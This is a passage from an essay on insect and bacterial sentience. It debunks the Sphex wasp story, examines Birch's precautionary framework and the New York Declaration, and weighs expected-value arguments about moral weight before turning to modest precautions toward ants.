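The stronger objection is that assuming bacteria are conscious hasn't yet led to many experiments. With bees, the same assumption suggests experiments such as masking a stimulus to see which kinds of learning disappear. The CBC theory makes this assumption about bacteria but has not produced a comparable test. Norris's idea that qualia might change which state a cell reaches comes closest.

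Including bacteria would also make the distortion much worse. A theory has to fit everything researchers have assumed to be conscious. Bacteria and humans share little besides the basic machinery of living cells, so a theory that covers both would probably attribute experience to this machinery. That is roughly the CBC theory, but here the conclusion would follow from the choice of organisms rather than from evidence about them.

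For these reasons, it makes sense to extend the assumption to ants when designing experiments, but to wait to extend it to bacteria until somebody can describe an experiment that depends on it.

### The wasp that checked forty times

People can also be too quick to decide that an insect has no mind. The most famous example is the story of *Sphex*, a digger wasp that paralyses crickets as food for her young. She leaves the cricket at the entrance to her burrow, goes inside as if to check the burrow, then comes out and drags the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and checks the burrow again. According to the story, the experimenter did this forty times and she never learned to pull the cricket straight in.

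Philosophers and cognitive scientists have used the story of the Sphex wasp for decades to show that apparently intelligent behaviour can be mindless. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such behaviour, and Daniel Dennett used the story repeatedly over 30 years. Keijzer traced it back to its source and found that the evidence had always been less clear-cut than the story suggests.

The French naturalist Henri Fabre reported the forty repetitions in 1879. But he also tested wasps of the same species from another colony, and after two or three trials they began dragging the cricket straight in. Later researchers got mixed results as well:

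| Researchers | What the wasps did |
|---|---|
| George and Elizabeth Peckham, about 1900 | One wasp changed her routine after four to seven moves |
| Gerard Baerends, 1941 | Wasps of another species repeated it up to 20 times, then stopped |
| Walter Teschner, 1959 | Wasps of a third species stopped after three or four times |
| Jane Brockmann, 1985 | Of 31 wasps, 12 repeated it all 15 times and 10 broke the routine |

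(Of Brockmann's remaining nine wasps, five gave up looking for the prey and four didn't finish for other reasons.)

The repetition may also be more useful than it looks. Some wasps turn round inside the burrow so that they can grasp the prey properly. Brockmann thought the routine helps keep prey from getting stuck in the burrow.

The engineer Dean Wooldridge, whose 1963 version of the story became the standard one, apparently took it from a book that described the Peckhams' contrary result in the next sentence. He left out that result, and he also left out Fabre's name, which made the story harder to check.

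Keijzer suggests two reasons why the wasp story spread. First, it suited both people who thought that human minds are fundamentally different from insect mechanisms and people who thought that humans are mechanisms too. Second, it puts the wasp entirely under the experimenter's control, and control stopped the moving displays from looking alive. Keijzer acknowledges that the second reason is speculative, but it would explain why the story seems to expose the wasp as a mechanism.

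Even if every wasp had repeated the routine forty times, this would be only slight evidence that wasps feel nothing. People who compulsively check a locked door are conscious, and often distressed. Keijzer points out that people also kept repeating the wasp story long after the evidence gave them reason to stop, and this doesn't show that they were mindless. Some wasps did change their routine, but that doesn't show that wasps have feelings either, since simple learning could explain the change.

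### How to check a report of a clever organism

Suppose a headline says that bacteria "vote to attack". The following steps would apply equally to a report that an insect is a mindless robot:

1. Find out what the researchers measured, and restate it with verbs that would also suit a machine. Here, the cells released an autoinducer and began making a toxin once it passed a threshold.
2. For each mental word, ask what result would have shown it to be wrong. If "voting" means expressing a preference, a cell that prefers not to attack should contribute less signal. If nobody looked for such a difference, drop the word.
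3. Work out whether the claim is about one organism or the group. A population can reach a threshold without any cell registering how many others there are.
4. Look for an experiment that separates the exciting explanation from a duller one. If a few isolated cells make toxin when someone adds autoinducer, they are responding to the molecule and not to the presence of a crowd.
5. Apply the same reasoning to a person and to a machine. "It's only chemistry" would rule out human feelings too, and "it responds to its surroundings" would let in a thermostat.
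6. Go back to the original study and see how many organisms the researchers tested, how many did something else, and whether anyone has repeated the result.
7. Estimate how much likelier the behaviour is if the organism has experiences than if it doesn't. If the answer is "hardly at all", leave your previous estimate of the probability nearly where it was, without cutting it to zero.

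## How should we treat ants and bacteria while the question is open?

People poison ant nests and take antibiotics every day, so they have to act before anyone knows whether ants or bacteria feel anything. If ants can suffer, an ordinary packet of ant powder may cause a great deal of pain. But if they can't, protecting them would use money and effort that could have helped an animal that can, and laws to protect them would restrict people without benefiting any ants.

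Birch (2024) argues in *The Edge of Sentience* that ignoring real feeling tends to be a worse mistake than assuming feeling where there is none. His opening example is Kate Bainbridge, who was unresponsive for about five months after inflammation of the brain and spinal cord. Staff presumed she was unconscious and never explained her feeding tube. Once she could use a keyboard, she described how painful and frightening the suction through her mouth had been.

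*Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2026) replies that the worse mistake differs from case to case. Treating Bainbridge as conscious would have taken little effort. But suppose a runaway trolley will either destroy a colony of ten million ants or kill your neighbour. "Erring on the side of caution" could mean saving the ants, who might suffer, or the neighbour, who certainly can. The philosopher Tomasz Żuradzki also asks Birch for a justification that varies with the kind of case. This criticism seems right, because explaining a feeding tube to an unconscious patient wastes only a minute, while withholding antibiotics to spare bacteria could kill someone with an infection.

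### Birch's precautionary scheme

Birch proposes that policymakers stop asking whether an organism is sentient and ask which of three categories it belongs to. (By "sentient" he means capable of valenced experience.)

- **Sentience candidate.** The evidence makes sentience a realistic possibility that it would be irresponsible to ignore. There is also enough evidence to identify what might harm the organism and to design precautions.
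- **Investigation priority.** The evidence falls short of that, but more research could plausibly change this, and human activity affects the organism in ways that might call for precautions.
- **Neither.**

A candidate for sentience need not be probably sentient, but our inability to rule sentience out is not enough, because at present everything would qualify on that basis.

Birch decides what is realistic by looking at which theories have a reasonable amount of evidence behind them. The most restrictive of these require a part of the prefrontal cortex that is distinctive to primates. The most inclusive require only a midbrain, or something that does the same job. Scientists who disagree about which theory is true can still agree that these are the ones to take seriously. The range excludes theories on which a spinal cord, or living tissue without nerves, is enough for experience.

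Birch counts all adult insects as sentience candidates. He thinks the evidence from bees and fruit flies is already sufficient for those insects. He extends the conclusion to other adult insects because they all have a central complex, the region that Klein and Barron compare to the vertebrate midbrain, and because he reasons the same way about little-studied fish. Ants therefore qualify mainly because of their anatomy. Birch calls this extension a judgement call that other experts might not make. He classes larvae, including ant larvae, only as investigation priorities because their central complex is not fully developed.

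Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues note in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework* (2025) that such recommendations usually rely on evidence from a few well-studied species but apply to a whole class of animals, partly to keep laws simple. This is sensible for lawmakers, but little of the evidence comes from ants, as is also true of the pain criteria.

Bacteria are in neither category. They have no brain and nothing that works like a midbrain, and Birch finds the evidence that they are sentient poor. Reber and colleagues claimed that bacteria fit the eight pain criteria "very nicely" once the references to nerves are deleted. Birch checked two of their supporting claims and found that, for avoidance learning in single cells, they cited only observations from the early 1900s of *Stentor*, which isn't a bacterium. For decision-making, they cited only a magazine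 article whose author had playfully suggested that *E. coli* has free will.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong ask why midbrain theories are considered credible while theories of cell sentience are dismissed as speculation. Howard and Symonds (2020) note in *Ethical considerations for invertebrates* that slime moulds can navigate mazes and trade speed against accuracy, so if we protect animals because they behave cleverly, it is unclear where protection should stop. Birch answers that insects have both the behaviour and a plausible brain mechanism, while slime moulds and bacteria have at most the behaviour. That is a reasonable place to draw a line, although it will not persuade anyone who doubts that experience needs a brain.

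### What a candidate is owed

Being a sentience candidate does not give an ant a right to life. It means that people should consider which precautions are proportionate to the risk of making it suffer. Birch wants panels of at least 150 randomly chosen citizens to decide this using four tests. Suppose a town is considering a ban on slow-acting ant poison in its parks:

1. **Permissibility in principle.** Could the measure ever be acceptable, given people's shared values? A ban on one product easily passes.
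2. **Adequacy.** Does it reduce the risk to an acceptable level, or at least by as much as any permissible measure could? It may fail if gardeners would simply switch to another slow poison.
3. **Reasonable necessity.** Does it avoid imposing more costs than it needs to? A ban on all pest control would probably fail.
4. **Consistency.** Does it fit with how the town handles similar risks, such as rat poison?

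Birch raises the worry that his scheme would force people to let ants roam across their kitchens or to give up driving. He expects a panel would reject such demands as unnecessary.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong suspect that this moderation comes from having only humans on the panel. They imagine giving each species seats in proportion to its numbers, its probability of sentience and its degree of sentience. If the world's roughly 10¹⁹ insects have a 10% chance of being a millionth as sentient as people, insects would get about a hundred seats for every human seat. They argue that Birch's principles don't clearly explain why human interests should get a much larger share of the seats than this.

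### The New York Declaration and the law

Scientists and philosophers launched the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness at New York University on 19 April 2024. Silene's *The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* (2024) reproduces the wording. The signatories say there is "strong scientific support" for conscious experience in other mammals and in birds, and "at least a realistic possibility" of it in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, "including, at minimum, cephalopod mollusks, decapod crustaceans, and insects". They add that where such a possibility exists, "it is irresponsible to ignore that possibility in decisions affecting that animal".

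The declaration therefore covers ants, but in a weaker category than mammals and birds. It does not cover bacteria, because they are not animals. The phrase "realistic possibility" is also vague. A scale that British officials use to describe probabilities reserves it for chances of at least 40%, a threshold Birch considers far too demanding.

Quanta Magazine's *Insects and Other Animals Have Consciousness, Experts Declare* (2024) described the declaration as a new consensus. *Premature declarations on animal consciousness*, written when the declaration had 480 signatories, calls it a "broad overstatement" that could hurt research. The signatures show that many researchers take insect experience seriously, but they add no evidence beyond the studies that persuaded those researchers.

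The declaration has no legal force. Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 covers crabs and lobsters, but Birch reported in 2024 that the law did not recognise insects as sentient. He proposes requiring insect farms to hold a licence and, where no code of good practice exists, to pay independent experts to write one. His colleagues at the London School of Economics are preparing a policy report on insect sentience, according to LSE's *Invertebrate Sentience*.

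### Multiplying by the numbers

Another approach is to calculate expected value by multiplying how much is at stake by the probability that it is at stake. This can also favour protecting an animal that probably feels nothing. It is worth giving up 1 unit to avoid a 1% chance of losing 1,000, because the expected loss is 10. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that precaution in the strict sense goes further. It might mean giving up 10 units to avoid a 1% chance of losing 500, although the expected loss is only 5.

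For a whole group of organisms, the calculation is

**expected weight = number of organisms × probability that they are sentient × weight of each one if they are**

where the weight is how much one organism's experience matters compared with a person's. Patrick Schultheiss and colleagues estimated in 2022 that about 2×10¹⁶ ants are alive at any time. The number of bacteria is roughly 10³⁰. With invented weights, and a 10% probability for ants, the results are:

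| | Number | Probability | Weight | Expected weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 8×10⁹ | 1 | 1 | 8×10⁹ |
| Ants | 2×10¹⁶ | 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ | 2×10⁹ |
| Bacteria | 10³⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁹ | 10¹¹ |

This calculation assumes a one in ten billion probability that bacteria are sentient, the top of the range Marcus Davis gave in the collection of personal estimates by Waldhorn and colleagues. It also gives each bacterium a thousandth of an ant's moral weight. Even so, bacteria collectively matter 50 times as much as ants and about 12 times as much as humans. The probability for bacteria would have to fall to two in a trillion for ants to matter as much.

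The philosopher Jeff Sebo calls this kind of result "Pascal's bugging", a pun on Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises a reward so vast that even a minute chance of receiving it seems to justify handing over your wallet. Sebo also describes a "rebugnant conclusion", that if we had to choose between a population of humans and a population of ants, we should choose the ants if they would have more pleasure in total.

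Sebo accepts the rebugnant conclusion in principle, assuming classical utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total happiness. But he thinks it has few drastic consequences for now. Insects may not have good lives on balance, since so many die young. Humans might also one day settle the galaxy and create far more happy microbes than Earth can hold, so this defence of humanity protects people partly because they might be useful to microbes. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong observe that the defence is temporary and depends on convenient facts.

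### Should minute probabilities decide?

The probability for bacteria is little more than a guess. Davis said that to estimate it, he had to estimate the chance that nearly everything he understood about sentience was wrong. He wondered whether that chance was one in ten thousand, one in a million or one in a hundred billion, and had no comparable cases to help him choose. With the weight in the table, the expected weight of bacteria ranges from 10¹⁰ at the lowest of these probabilities to 10¹⁷ at the highest.

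The weight is just as uncertain. If a bacterium's weight is 10⁻¹⁸ instead of 10⁻⁹, all the bacteria on Earth together count as much as 100 people. But the larger weight dominates an average over the two, so even a 1% chance that the weight is 10⁻⁹ makes bacteria count as much as a billion people.

The same reasoning applies to atoms. Earth contains about 10⁵⁰ of them. Suppose someone gives each atom a one in 10²⁰ chance of feeling anything, and a billionth of a bacterium's moral weight. Atoms then outweigh bacteria by 10 to 1 in total. Anyone who puts bacteria first because of the calculation needs a reason not to put atoms first. If the reason is that the probability for atoms is too small and too arbitrary, the same objection applies to bacteria.

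People who worry about microbes reply that a small probability of suffering is not zero. They point out that scientists have loosened their standards for recognising suffering before, extending them from humans to other mammals and then, for some, to insects. The standards might loosen again, since signals *within* a cell could matter as well as signals between nerve cells. They argue that even a little credence in views that treat a microbe's stress responses, or its reactions to predators, as evidence of suffering would be enough to justify some concern.

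This is a good argument against certainty that bacteria feel nothing, but a weaker one for acting on the possibility that they do. People sensibly guard against unlikely events, as when they fasten a seat belt for a short drive, but they have accident statistics and know that the belt helps. Experiments on bees and flies have also changed the probability that ants feel something, since the results could have been different. The behaviour of bacteria has hardly changed the probability that they feel anything, so the probability used in the calculation depends almost entirely on someone's initial estimate.

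Sebo proposes limiting the problem by giving moral consideration to any being with a *non-negligible* chance of mattering, which means that chances below some threshold can be ignored. If the threshold were one in a thousand, ants would be above it even on Davis's lowest estimate of 2%, and bacteria would be below it even on his highest. Peter Hurford's estimate for bacteria, "less than 1%", could be above or below it.

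Any threshold for the probability of sentience is somewhat arbitrary, because a tiny change in probability can take an organism from full consideration to none. Thresholds can also fail badly when risks add up. If a factory exposes each of 10,000 people to a one in 2,000 chance of death, about five people will die, so it would be wrong to ignore every one of those chances as too small. The risk for bacteria does not add up in this way, because presumably either nearly all bacteria are sentient or none are. If the chance that they are sentient is one in ten billion, it stays one in ten billion however many bacteria there are, and a threshold can exclude it without overlooking a likely disaster.

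Sebo sometimes writes as though there were no threshold. One of his chapters is called "If You Might Matter, We Should Assume You Do", and Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong object that a one-in-a-trillion chance is too small to justify that assumption. Sebo himself says that he need not devote his life to the microbes in his body, but these critics find his basis for this unclear. A threshold would give him one, although he would still have to defend where he set it.

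### Helping an ant and helping a bacterium

Even someone who rejects thresholds has to find something to do for bacteria. A large expected weight shows how much might be at stake, not which action would help. For a simple choice in which the possible help and harm are equally large,

**expected benefit = expected weight of those affected × (chance of helping − chance of harming)**

If the two chances are equal, the benefit is zero, whether the act affects ten bacteria or 10³⁰.

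For bacteria, nobody has a good reason to think that a precaution is more likely to help than to harm. If a bacterium had feelings, it might find dividing pleasant, painful or neither. Disinfecting a worktop kills billions of cells, but it also prevents their descendants from being born and dying. Refusing antibiotics does not clearly spare bacteria either, because the immune system will kill many of them anyway. Someone committed to expected value can rightly reply that even a slight difference between the chances of helping and harming would matter when so much is at stake, but they would have to know which chance was greater. Bacteria therefore also fail the practical half of Birch's definition of a sentience candidate, which requires enough evidence to design precautions.

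Antibiotics, cooking and clean water save the lives of people, who can certainly suffer. We have no reason to treat bacteria differently until someone designs an experiment whose result would change what we should do.

It is much easier to guess what would be bad for ants, if they can suffer, than what would be bad for bacteria. Injury, harmful heat and slow poisoning are obvious candidates, and some precautions take little effort. For example, sealing a crack in a kitchen wall might spare 5,000 ants from each spending a day dying of poison. With the probability and weight in the table, this is equivalent to sparing one person about 43 seconds of similar suffering. Davis's range of 2% to 50% for ants gives anything from 9 seconds to three and a half minutes. The weight is still a guess, but sealing the crack takes only a few minutes and also keeps ants out next year, so it is worth doing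 anyway.

Researchers can take easy precautions too. The insect physiologist Vincent Wigglesworth recommended decades ago that they inactivate an insect's nervous system before injuring it. Craig Eisemann and colleagues endorsed this in the 1984 review that argued against the idea that insects feel pain, and noted that it also makes the insect easier to handle. Even an experimenter who doubts that ants feel anything therefore has little reason to object.

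The choice is harder when a nest has to be destroyed, for instance because stinging ants have settled under a playground. Birch's principles support killing the ants quickly, and he thinks it would be proportionate to ban boiling sentience candidates alive without stunning them first. This counts against pouring boiling water into a nest. But poison can be slow, and Birch reports a frustrating lack of evidence about which pesticides are more humane. Until there is better evidence, someone who has to destroy a nest can reasonably choose the method that seems likely to kill the ants fastest.

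The easiest case to judge is when people kick open a nest to watch the ants swarm out in defence. If ants can feel alarm or pain, this may cause a great deal of both, and people who leave the nest alone lose only a moment's entertainment.
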